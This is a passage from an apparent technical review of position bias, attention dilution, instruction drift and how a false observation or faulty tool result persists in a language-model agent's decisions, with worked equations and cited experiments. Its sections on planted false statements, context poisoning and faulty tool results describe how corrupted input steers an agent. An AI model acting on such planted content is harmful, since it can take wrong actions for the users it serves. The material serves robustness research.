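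How accuracy varies with position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues, such as words the missing sentence shares with its neighbours, rather than to better understanding of the middle.

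The position curve can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) moved an answer passage through a fixed set of nine distractors. On 800 questions, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters was 5.2 points more accurate with the answer at the start than in the middle. Two state-space models of similar size, which use a running memory instead of attention, had no advantage at the start, although all three models had one at the end. On a 200-question subset, a different prompt template cut the transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5, and repeating the question before and after the passages gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage at the start that it had previously lacked.

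Most of the evidence on tasks that need several facts at once is older. In *Needle Threading* (2024), models had to return up to 25 values from one long input. Accuracy fell faster with length than when they had to return a single value, and several models dropped below 20 per cent near their context limits, although GPT-4o stayed close to perfect. Length affected accuracy much more than the number of values did. Nobody seems to have published accuracy by position on such tasks for the strongest models of late 2026.

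### Attention bias and calibration

Theories about the mask and the residual path explain why average influence can have a U-shape before training. To explain wrong answers, one has to look at trained models. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, took a 7-billion-parameter model, Vicuna, and examined questions that it got wrong when the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages. Its replies tended to borrow their wording from the first passage, even after Hsieh and colleagues had shuffled the order. The average attention per passage had a U-shape that also survived shuffling. In 74 per cent of the examples, the passage that the reply most resembled was among the ten with the most attention. (A first-token sink can't explain this directly, because the prompt opened with the question and not with the first passage.)

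They modelled the attention that passage $x$ receives at position $k$ as a sum:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k) = \mathrm{rel}(x) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \epsilon ,$$

where $\mathrm{rel}$ stands for relevance to the question, $\mathrm{bias}$ for the effect of position and $\epsilon$ for noise. If this holds, one can measure the bias by putting a meaningless dummy passage at position $k$ and subtracting the attention that it gets:

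$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k) - \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{dummy}},k) \approx \mathrm{rel}(x) - \mathrm{rel}(x_{\text{dummy}}) .$$

The last term is the same for every passage, so the difference ranks passages by relevance alone. Suppose the first passage gets attention of 0.08 and the answer passage, in the middle, gets 0.05. If the dummy gets 0.075 in the first position and 0.02 in the middle, the calibrated values are 0.005 and 0.03, and the answer passage now ranks higher.

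With 20 passages and the answer in the middle, raw attention ranked the answer passage in the top three in 21 per cent of cases, barely above the 15 per cent expected by chance. Calibrated attention did so in 68 per cent. So the model's attention did respond to relevance in the middle, but position bias hid this.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention itself, keeping the total on the passages constant but dividing it according to calibrated relevance. With the answer in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across two question sets and two 7-billion-parameter models. This is better evidence than the correlation with wording, because it shows that changing attention changes the answers. The method needs an extra run of the model for every passage position, and the additive formula is only an approximation. The formula implies, for example, that if one passage gets more attention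 than another at one position, it should do so at every other position. This held in 72 per cent of the comparisons, where chance would give 50.

### Position signals and training tasks

Position encodings are one source of bias in attention, but Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* that the hidden states also carry position information, because the causal mask lets each token attend to a different number of earlier tokens. They tested this on Mistral-7B with a list of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the mask so that the tokens of the wanted pair could attend only to themselves, as if the pair were at the start of the list. They didn't change the mask in layers 15 to 20, where the model retrieves the pair. Attention to the pair in those later layers rose at every position in the list, and a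 pair in the middle did almost as well as one at the beginning.

But the altered mask also keeps the content of neighbouring pairs out of the wanted pair's states, which alone might make the pair easier to match. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They found single coordinates of the internal state whose average value rises or falls steadily with position. When they subtracted a fixed amount from one of these coordinates at a given pair, attention to that pair increased. Rescaling one such coordinate only when computing the last token's attention improved results on lost-in-the-middle tests by up to 15.2 per cent.

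Other researchers look for the cause in the training data and tasks. Wu and colleagues had produced a U-shape in small networks only when they put the useful item at the two ends of the training sequences. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, produced one without favouring the beginning. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 words, using two tasks from memory research. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last few words. Models trained on the first task usually began recalling from the start of the list, while models trained on the second did better on words near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had a U-shaped accuracy curve. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything when trained on both, but it began recalling from either end.

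Since the whole-list task weighs every position equally, Salvatore and colleagues attribute the preference for the start of the list to left-to-right processing. A recurrent network trained on the same task showed this preference too, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. When they disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks, the first words lost their advantage. But in the GPT-2 models, recall fell across the whole list, so this experiment doesn't show that sinks specifically cause the advantage.

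If training causes part of the effect, different training should be able to remove that part. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text. After this training, the model lost much less information from the middle of its context.

### Influence, retrieval and reasoning

People use "lost in the middle" for three different claims, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that small changes to mid-context tokens barely change the output, which is a claim about gradient influence. The second is that the model fails to retrieve a mid-context fact when asked for it. The third is that the model retrieves the fact but fails to reason with it.

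Low gradient influence doesn't imply failed retrieval. Chowdhury measured a deep valley of influence in the middle of the context for a trained Qwen2-0.5B model. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026, a different Liu) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in neutral text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a later model of the same size, answered almost perfectly in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. The experiments used different models and texts, but they show that a deep valley in the average gradient can have little effect on retrieval. Successful retrieval can even lower the gradient by making the model more certain of its answer.

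Veseli and colleagues designed their test to separate retrieval from reasoning. One example states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states outright. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining both statements. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it also answered the reasoning question correctly 72 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question wrong, it answered the reasoning question correctly only 35 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The U-shape was strong after failed retrieval and much weaker after successful retrieval, so most of the position effect in reasoning seems to come from retrieval.

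The test separates retrieval failures from reasoning failures imperfectly. Half of all blind guesses on a true-or-false question are right, so if a model finds the statement 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, one in nine of its correct retrieval answers is luck. A hard example may also cause both failures without one causing the other. But even after correct retrieval, these models got 18 to 28 per cent of the reasoning questions wrong, so finding a fact doesn't guarantee using it properly. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting accuracy after successful retrieval separately.

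### Why a false statement in the middle can still do harm

A corrupted observation in the middle of the context can still change a model's action, even when the model's test accuracy for facts placed there is zero. Suppose a model chooses whichever answer has the higher score. A statement at the end of the context adds 3 to the score of the answer it supports, and the same statement in the middle adds 1. On test questions where a wrong answer starts 2 points ahead, the model is always right when the fact is at the end and always wrong when it is in the middle. Now suppose the robot uses this model and scores stopping 0.5 higher than driving on. A false report of a clear aisle in the middle of its context adds 1 to the score for driving on, so the robot drives on.

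The original results contain signs of this. Even with the answer passage at its worst position, MPT-30B-Instruct scored 20 points higher than it did with no passages. The distractors rarely contained an acceptable answer, so the "lost" passage must have changed about a fifth of the model's answers. A false passage with the same influence could change about as many. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) makes a related point about programs that shorten a long input by cutting out its middle: "the middle being hard to use does not mean it is unused".

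Better retrieval can make corrupted observations more of a problem. Every fact in McKinnon's test was invented and added to the series' transcript, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated all of them, including those hundreds of thousands of words from either end. This was correct, because the questions were about the altered transcript and nothing in it contradicted the inserted lines. But a model that finds a planted true statement anywhere in its context will presumably find a false one just as easily.

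A false statement competes with the true one when both are in the context. In Liu's experiments, some contexts contained rival statements that gave the same key a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five small models were 97 to 100 per cent accurate without a rival and 25 to 52 per cent accurate with at least one. Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right code's probability fell compared with a short context. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 with no rival, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. A loss of 1.37 means that the right code kept about a quarter of its probability, whereas an even split between two contradictory codes would have left it half.

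So these models could find a lone fact at almost any depth but failed to when something contradicted it. Low accuracy on a true statement may be a sign that other statements, some perhaps false, are influencing the answer. Liu placed the rival statements at random and doesn't report how the harm varied with their position, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rival in the middle does less harm than one at the end. Behera and colleagues move a single true passage while keeping the question and the other passages fixed. Their design could answer that question if the moved passage were false.

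## How the influence of a fixed passage fades as the context grows

Tests like these vary where a statement sits in an input of fixed length. But an agent's history usually grows, so an old false reading is followed by more and more tokens. Dilution is the decline in a fixed token's share of attention as the context grows. It's easy to prove that dilution must happen eventually, but the proofs apply only at enormous lengths. Measurements at realistic lengths show that the fading is slow.

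Dilution matters for agents with long windows, but it matters little for the small robot agent with K = 30, whose context stops growing at 90 tokens.

### Why one token's share must shrink

Suppose that every logit in a head lies between $-A$ and $A$. A token then gets the most attention when its own logit is $A$ and all $n-1$ others are $-A$, so its weight is at most

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)\,e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1} .$$

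With $A = 5$, $e^{2A}$ is about 22,000, so the bound on the right is above 1, and too loose to be useful, until the context passes 22,000 tokens. The tighter expression on the left is 0.96 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 22,000, and it falls to 0.01 only at about 2.2 million.

Dilution can set in late. If the head that responds to aisle readings gives the false reading a logit of 12 and every other token a logit of 0, the reading's attention weight is 0.99 in a context of 1,000 tokens, 0.94 at 10,000, 0.62 at 100,000 and 0.14 at a million.

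*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) extended the argument from one head to a whole network. Changing a single input symbol other than the last changes the final state at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length $n$. The proof tracks this difference layer by layer. It can stay large at the changed position, because the residual connection preserves it. Every other position takes in at most a fraction of order $1/n$ of it, plus differences from elsewhere that are already of order $1/n$. A fixed number of layers multiplies the constant, but the bound still shrinks as $1/n$. A recurrent network has no such limit. If its state records whether the number of ones so far is even, flipping any bit flips the final state, however long the input.

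The constant in Hahn's proof is very large because each layer multiplies it by at least $4(1+e^{2A})^2$. With $A = 5$, two layers and one head, the bound falls below the size of the original change only when $n$ exceeds about $4 \times 10^{18}$. Hahn stresses that the result is asymptotic. The proof as written also compares the two inputs under identical attention weights, although changing a key shifts those weights. Including that shift doesn't alter the rate, because the amount of weight that moves is also of order $1/n$.

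A causal mask changes this slightly. In Hahn's network every position reads all $n$ symbols, whereas a mask gives the first token extra paths to the output. In the earlier example with two layers of uniform attention and no residual path, token 1's share falls roughly as $(\ln n)/n$. It is 0.521 for four tokens and 0.0075 for 1,000 tokens, where a single layer would give 0.001.

Even a tiny influence can decide an answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that reports whether a string of bits starts with a 1. If the first position has a logit advantage of $c$, the output score is

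$$s = \pm\frac12\cdot\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1} ,$$

with a plus sign if the first bit is 1. For $c = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.516. The probability approaches one half as the string grows but always stays on the correct side, so flipping the first bit flips the answer at any length. This works because the other positions contribute exactly nothing. In trained networks they do contribute, and a weak signal can drown: a model that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of 10 bits was hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. For an agent, then, a small influence is harmless only if the preferred action leads the alternatives by a clear enough margin.

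The argument also depends on bounded logits. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied all logits by $\log n$, the first position's weight for $c = 1$ became $n/(2n-1)$, which stays above one half.

### Measured decay in small language models

Xiang measured how fast influence fades using the paired runs described earlier, in which two different prompts precede the same human-written text. The models were three sizes of Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters, and two of Qwen2.5, up to 1.5 billion. The main experiment had 100 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of difference: one replaced word, a paraphrase, a French translation, or two unrelated sentences. The prompts averaged roughly 30 tokens, and eight Wikipedia passages followed each pair.

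Xiang recorded the difference between the internal states at 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. Averaging over the eight passages left only the part that did not depend on the later text. Its size fell roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. The last column below gives $10^{1/\alpha}$, the factor by which $t$ must grow for the difference to shrink tenfold.

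| Model | α in the first layer | α in the last layer measured | Growth in t for a tenfold fall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.36 | 600 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 33 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1,100 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.18 | 360,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 53 |
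| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 66 |

Beyond the first few layers, the exponents were mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models and between 0.2 and 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster as the context grows.

The rate of fading depended little on how much the prompts differed. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a single replaced word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The difference between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59. A larger initial difference shrinks at about the same rate, so it takes longer to reach any given size.

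The averaging behind these numbers removes any difference that points in a different direction for each continuation, but if the passage contains an error, such a difference could still do harm. Without this cancellation the decay was slower, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67 in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m. The decay also depends on the later text. When Xiang put the Wikipedia sentences in random order, α fell by 0.09 to 0.18 in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-1b. Coherent text may give the heads more relevant recent content to attend to, though Xiang did not test this. An agent's log of readings and tool outputs doesn't look much like Wikipedia text, shuffled or not, so these exponents may not apply to it.

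The power law also began to fail at the longest distances in Qwen2.5-0.5B. From 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the local exponent dropped to between 0.23 and 0.57, depending on the layer. Xiang ruled out estimation bias, a sink specific to one prompt and the structure of the text as causes. In the first layer, attention to the prompt swung by about 30 per cent around a $1/t$ curve. RoPE's cosines could produce such swings, but nobody has linked the period of the swings to RoPE's rotation speeds.

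### What a power law implies

With α between 0.55 and 0.7, the difference falls tenfold when the number of elapsed tokens grows by a factor of about 27 to 66. A difference measured 16 tokens after the prompt therefore falls to a tenth of its size between 430 and 1,050 tokens after the prompt. If the law held that far, the difference would fall to a hundredth between 11,500 and 69,000 tokens after the prompt.

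Under exponential forgetting, the difference would instead lose a fixed share at every token. At a loss of 1 per cent per token, 0.37 of it would be left after 100 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000. A power law with α = 0.6 that starts at 1 falls faster at first but more slowly later, leaving 0.063 after 100 tokens and 0.016 after 1,000.

The two laws also differ in their totals. Xiang does not add up the measured differences over time, but the fitted exponents make the calculation easy. For α below 1,

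$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{T^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} ,$$

which grows without limit. For α = 0.6, the exact sum is about 38 after 1,000 tokens, 98 after 10,000 and 248 after 100,000. The exponential's sum never exceeds 99. Even α = 1 wouldn't make the power law's sum finite, since it would still grow like the logarithm of $T$. This is a sum of differences in internal states, and most of them may never change an action. It does mean that one can't cap the lifetime effect of an early error by pointing out that its influence fades.

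Short experiments can't distinguish the two laws. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write 100-token poems, then recomputed each token's probability under a different prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between a prompt that asked for a poem and one that asked for a rating roughly halved between tokens 10 and 100. They fitted an exponential that levels off at a floor, but the confidence interval for the floor ran from zero to about 40 per cent of the starting gap. A power law with an exponent near 0.3 would match the two ends of the curve equally well. The experiment adds evidence that fading also occurs in output probabilities and in larger models. But in Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap between writing and rating prompts did not shrink to the size of the smaller gap between two writing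 prompts.

### The theorem and its constant

Xiang also proves that the difference must fade in the long run. For prompts of at most $P$ tokens and a network of $L$ layers,

$$\|D_L(t)\| \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t} ,$$

where $C_L$ depends on the network but not on $t$ or $P$. Apart from the logarithms, this is dilution at rate $1/t$. The logarithms come from relay. In the first layer, the later tokens are identical in both runs, so a difference can come only from attention to the prompt, whose share is at most of order $P/t$. In the second layer, attention also averages over later tokens that already differ. Averaging $1/j$ over all positions up to $t$ gives roughly $(\ln t)/t$, and each further layer can add another logarithm.

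The proof requires the logits to stay bounded and the vectors entering the normalisation steps to stay away from zero. The first condition follows from the architecture when each block normalises its input before computing queries and keys. The second is needed because rescaling a nearly zero vector can greatly magnify a small difference. Xiang checked the second condition on the sequences in the experiments but did not prove it for all inputs, and some vectors came close to zero in the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The theorem does not cover ALiBi, sliding windows or linear attention, so it does not apply to hybrids such as Kimi K3.

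Xiang acknowledges that the bound is numerically useless at measurable lengths. It becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits that a query produces. In the untrained Pythia-160m, the median gap was about 2. After training, it was 17 to 18 in the first three layers and larger in deep layers. Even the gap in the first three layers puts $Pe^{\Delta}$ in the hundreds of millions of tokens for these prompts. The logarithms alone would make the bound too large to be useful. With 12 layers, a 26-token prompt and $C_L$ set to 1, its value at $t = 1{,}000$ is about $3 \times 10^{12}$.

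So exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 neither contradict the theorem nor follow from it. For untrained networks, a simplified model that Xiang solves exactly gives a better explanation. It assumes that attention is uniform and that each layer passes on a fixed multiple of the difference. The solution has the same logarithms as the bound, so no proof could remove them in general. With one fitted number per layer, the model also closely reproduces the curves of the untrained Pythia-1b. No comparable model exists for trained networks.

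### Direct and relayed influence

Xiang separated direct influence from relay by splitting each head's output into the part from prompt positions and the part from later positions, then taking the difference between the two runs. For layer 11 of Pythia-160m, over the course of training:

| Training step | α, total | α, direct part | α, relayed part | Relay's share of the late squared difference |
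|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 512 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 143,000 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 53% |

Before training, almost all of the late influence is relayed, and this relayed influence barely fades over the measured range. Between training steps 128 and 512, it starts to fade as the context grows. The first token still gets almost no attention at that stage, so attention sinks can't be the original cause of the fading in this model.

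In the last row, the total fades faster than either part because the two parts increasingly point in opposite directions and cancel. Some of this cancellation is automatic, since any attention weight that leaves the prompt has to land on later tokens. The 53 per cent is therefore not a share of influence in the ordinary sense, and Xiang treats only the total as reliable in trained models. The cancellation here is a real counterpart to Huan and Yuan's three-position example, which seemed contrived.

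### Raising the prompt's logits

If dilution causes the fading, cancelling the dilution should stop it. Xiang added $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the logits of the prompt's tokens, where $q$ is the query's position and $P$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Under uniform attention, this keeps the prompt's share of attention near one half. Without the added term, a 26-token prompt's share falls to about 0.026 after 1,000 tokens.

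In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, the bias lowered α from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one, where it also raised perplexity by 16 per cent. Tuning the bias to each head brought α slightly below zero, meaning that the prompt's influence grew with time, but perplexity more than doubled.

As a control, Xiang applied an equally strong bias to a stretch of the same length at the start of the continuation. This lowered α only to 0.53 in the last measured layer. In layer 6 the control had a larger effect, lowering α from 0.56 to 0.34, about half the reduction produced by the prompt bias. This result doesn't support Xiang's description of the prompt bias as the only one that substantially flattens the decay. It makes sense that the control had some of the same effect, because the first tokens after the prompt have absorbed part of the prompt.

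The intervention shows that the prompt fades because it loses attention. It is weaker evidence that the prompt loses attention because the number of tokens grows. A recency preference or competition from more relevant text would also lower the prompt's share of attention, and the same bias would counteract either effect.

### What survives in freely generated text

All of these runs hold the later text fixed. In a separate test, Xiang had the models generate 32 continuations for each prompt and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts a continuation came from, using word counts in a short window. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with accuracies of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m, where chance is 0.5.

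When the same continuation followed both prompts, though, a difference in language faded about as fast as a difference of one word. The language must therefore have persisted mainly through the generated text. A French prompt makes the first words French, and every later word follows text already in French. Even so, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations per scene switched language.

The test used three scenes, and word counts could miss subtler traces of a prompt. Still, it is a clear case of a prompt's influence lasting longer through its consequences than through memory. An early error that changes what an agent does could also persist through its consequences.

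### Instruction drift

Chatbot users may notice fading as instruction drift, a gradual loss of compliance with an instruction given at the start. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the context such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, compliance dropped markedly within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could pick up only from the other's replies.

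They suspected that attention to the system prompt was falling, so they tracked the share of attention it received from one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If new tokens diluted attention uniformly, the share would decline smoothly, and the model's own words would reduce it as much as the user's. One head is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that the content of the new tokens matters as well as their number.

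Newer models still become less accurate at following a constraint as the conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using constraints from real chats, such as avoiding all pronouns. With one constraint, set in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average between the first and last turns. When two more constraints were added later, it fell by 63 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. A language model scored the answers, and it judged about 94 per cent of test answers correctly.

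In another condition, Canaverde and colleagues replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Each replacement restored accuracy to its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than before. Dilution alone would predict a lower starting accuracy and a slower decline, because a constraint that arrives late in a long context starts with a smaller share of attention, and a few more turns hardly change that share. The old constraints, and the replies that followed them, may be competing with the new one.

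Not every test finds drift, and not all drift is fading:

- In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o kept all 12 tracked facts over at least 140 noisy turns and a DeepSeek model did so over 200. But the conversation repeated the facts or kept them present throughout, so this was hardly a test of one early passage.
- *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a four-turn conversation in which GPT-4.1 kept to its constraints while Llama-3.1-8B broke a word limit. A reminder put the smaller model right at once.
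- In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-Mini departed from its goal in a simulated investment task under a vague system prompt but kept to it consistently once the prompt spelled out the requirement.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other possible causes of the fading, including a weak ability to suppress competing text and a trained tendency to please the user. Whatever the cause, raising attention to the instruction helps. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Xiang's logit bias at half strength raised the share of long outputs written entirely in French, as instructed, from 31 to 94 per cent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant bias worked as well as one that grew with the context, so more attention to the instruction helps even if the instruction's share of attention still declines. However, the bias also made the model discuss the instruction itself in many more outputs.

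### An error that arrives in mid-trajectory

The paired-prompt experiments tested only text at the very start of the context, in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, over at most 2,048 tokens. The Wikipedia passages were also unrelated to the prompts, whereas an agent's later observations often concern the same aisle as the false one. Applying α = 0.6 to a reading that arrives at token 10,000 would therefore be a mistake.

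Dilution depends on the length of the context. For a prompt at the start, that length is almost equal to the time since the prompt, but for a later error it can be much greater than the time since the error. In one layer of uniform attention, a token at position 10,000 has a share of 1/10,000 when it arrives and 1/11,000 after another 1,000 tokens, a fall of 9 per cent. A 26-token prompt at the start of the context loses 97 per cent of its share over the next 1,000 tokens. Relay slows the late token's decline further, to about 4 per cent with 24 layers that each take a twentieth of their output from attention.

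Trained heads that favour recent tokens work in the other direction and could make the error's influence drop quickly over the first few hundred tokens after it. A test that varies only the text at the beginning can't show either effect. To separate them, one could insert the same false reading at, say, positions 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of otherwise identical histories, keep all later tokens fixed, and record the change in the action scores at each lag.

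## How long a corrupted observation affects an agent

Holding every later token fixed isolates an early error's direct effect on a model's outputs. When an agent is running, though, the error can also change the later tokens. If a robot acts on a false reading, its later observations change too, so the error can keep affecting the robot after the reading no longer directly affects the model's outputs.

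### Three routes to a later action

A false reading from step 20 can affect the action at step 45 in three ways. The position that computes the action can attend directly to the reading, or it can attend to later tokens that carry information from it. The reading can also affect the action through the consequences of earlier actions based on it, even if the model's internal state retains no trace of the reading.

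A corrupted observation can keep affecting an agent's actions after it has left the context window. Suppose a robot's window holds two time steps, and the robot drives if its newest reading shows a clear aisle or if its last action was to drive. It is standing still and the aisle is blocked, but a false "clear" reading at step 20 makes it drive. The reading at step 21 is correct, but the robot drives again because its last action was to drive. It keeps driving at every later step for the same reason, even though the false reading leaves the window at step 22. Decision Transformer also takes its own past actions as input, so it could learn a similar policy.

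To write the split down, let $c$ be the true reading and $c'$ the false one. Let $u(c)$ be the tokens that follow when the agent runs freely after reading $c$, and let $f$ be the score the model gives to some later action. Then

$$f(c',u(c')) - f(c,u(c)) = \underbrace{f(c',u(c)) - f(c,u(c))}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{f(c',u(c')) - f(c',u(c))}_{\text{consequences}} .$$

The memory part includes both direct attention and relay, because the later tokens are the same in both of its terms. Blocking attention from the deciding position to the false reading in every layer would leave only relay, though this separation is imperfect because the blocked weight would have to go to other tokens. The split between memory and consequences isn't unique. One could instead compare the two readings with $u(c')$ as the later tokens, and the memory part would be larger if the old reading matters more once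 the robot is in the wrong aisle.

If the program removes the false reading from the window and recomputes every internal state from the remaining tokens, as Chen and colleagues' agent does, $f$ no longer depends on the reading and the memory part is exactly zero. If the program instead keeps the cached keys and values of later tokens, the reading can still affect the output by relay, because the model computed those keys and values while the reading was in its context.

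### A reading that moves through the window

In an agent that rereads its last K observations from scratch at each step, the false reading moves from the newest position to the oldest. If the model gives more weight to both ends of its context than to the middle, the reading's influence should fall after it arrives, rise again shortly before it leaves the window, and then drop to zero.

This is an inference from influence profiles measured in language models. The two-layer model with uniform attention and half-and-half mixing shows how it would work. Each time step again counts as one token, and the window holds 30 steps.

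| Step | Place of the false reading in the window | Share with a 30-step window | Share if the program removes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20th of 20 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 21 | 20th of 21 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 20th of 30 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 10th of 30 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 49 | 1st of 30 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 50 | removed | 0 | 0.015 |

Until step 30 the window is still filling, and the reading's share falls through dilution. After that, the program drops the oldest step each time it adds a new one. The reading moves towards the front, where the causal mask gives it more influence, and by step 49 its share is twice what it was at step 21. In the last column the same reading gets just as old but never moves forward, and its share keeps falling. So the late rise comes from trimming the history, and an agent that keeps its whole history shouldn't show it.

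A permanent first token would weaken the effect. If the program always keeps a start token at the front and attention stays uniform, the reading can move no further forward than second place, and its share at step 49 is 0.041 instead of 0.050. An attention sink would weaken the effect much more. If every later position gives nine tenths of its attention to the start token, the reading's share rises by only 17 per cent between steps 30 and 49, compared with 145 per cent in the table. Decision Transformer has no permanent start token.

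The argument could also fail if training has led the model to ignore the oldest observations in its window, or if a head that attends to readings about the aisle may do so equally well at any position. Nobody seems to have measured the curve in a control task. Replaying a recorded run with one observation replaced would measure it, but the replay would have to cover all thirty lags, because stopping after the first few would miss the predicted rise.

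### One false tool result with the later steps replayed

A replay test of this kind exists for a language-model agent, though it covers only a few steps. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, used a customer-service benchmark in which an agent looks up and changes retail orders. At each step the agent calls one of 16 tools or replies to the customer. In each of 53 tasks, they replaced the true result of one mid-task request for order details with a faulty one. They then replayed the benchmark's reference actions, with true results for all later calls, and computed the probability that the model, Qwen3-8B, assigned to each possible next action.

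The faulty result was an error message, a record with the wrong order status, or a record with a payment identifier that wasn't the customer's. The table gives the number of tasks in which the fault moved the model's first choice away from the reference action, minus the number in which the fault moved it towards that action. The totals differ because some tasks lacked the relevant field or ended early.

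| Fault | On arrival | One call later | Two calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | −2 of 53 | 6 of 51 | 11 of 41 |
| Wrong order status | 0 of 46 | 1 of 45 | 9 of 39 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 0 of 37 | −1 of 37 | −1 of 33 |

The wrong status had no net effect when it arrived but a clear one two calls later, with ten moves away from the reference action and one towards it. The toy policy that put most of its weight on the previous reading had a similar delay. Here the delay probably depends on when a decision needs the information. An order's status matters when the agent is about to change the order, which may be several calls after the agent looked it up. If so, no general curve over positions can predict which lag has the greatest influence.

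The faults also led to different actions. From the faulty result onwards, the error message changed the model's first choice 28 times, and in 16 of these the new choice was a tool that reads the records again. The wrong status changed the first choice 15 times, but never to a tool that rereads the records. In nine cases the new first choice was an action that alters the database. In a free run, such an action would have further consequences, which could continue after the false status was no longer in the model's memory.

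Xu and colleagues also measured how unexpected each result was, given everything before it, but this was a poor guide to how much harm the result did. The wrong payment identifier was usually unexpected, because the correct one had appeared earlier in the context, yet it hardly affected the next action. The wrong status wasn't consistently unexpected, but it affected later actions more.

These measurements cover one model and very short lags. Even in runs without a fault, the reference action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of the tasks by the second call after the point where the fault would occur. The replayed history had therefore already drifted from what the model would have done, and Xu and colleagues stop interpreting the results there. Their design excludes consequences but doesn't separate direct attention from relay.

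### Errors that the agent writes down again

An error can last much longer if the agent copies it into its output at every step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time, with reasoning switched off. Each answer had to include a running count of the records, and the program put each answer back into the model's context. A little after step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one answer before it entered the context.

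Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In a second set of runs, each later message included the correct count, and the count was correct again within two steps in all 20.

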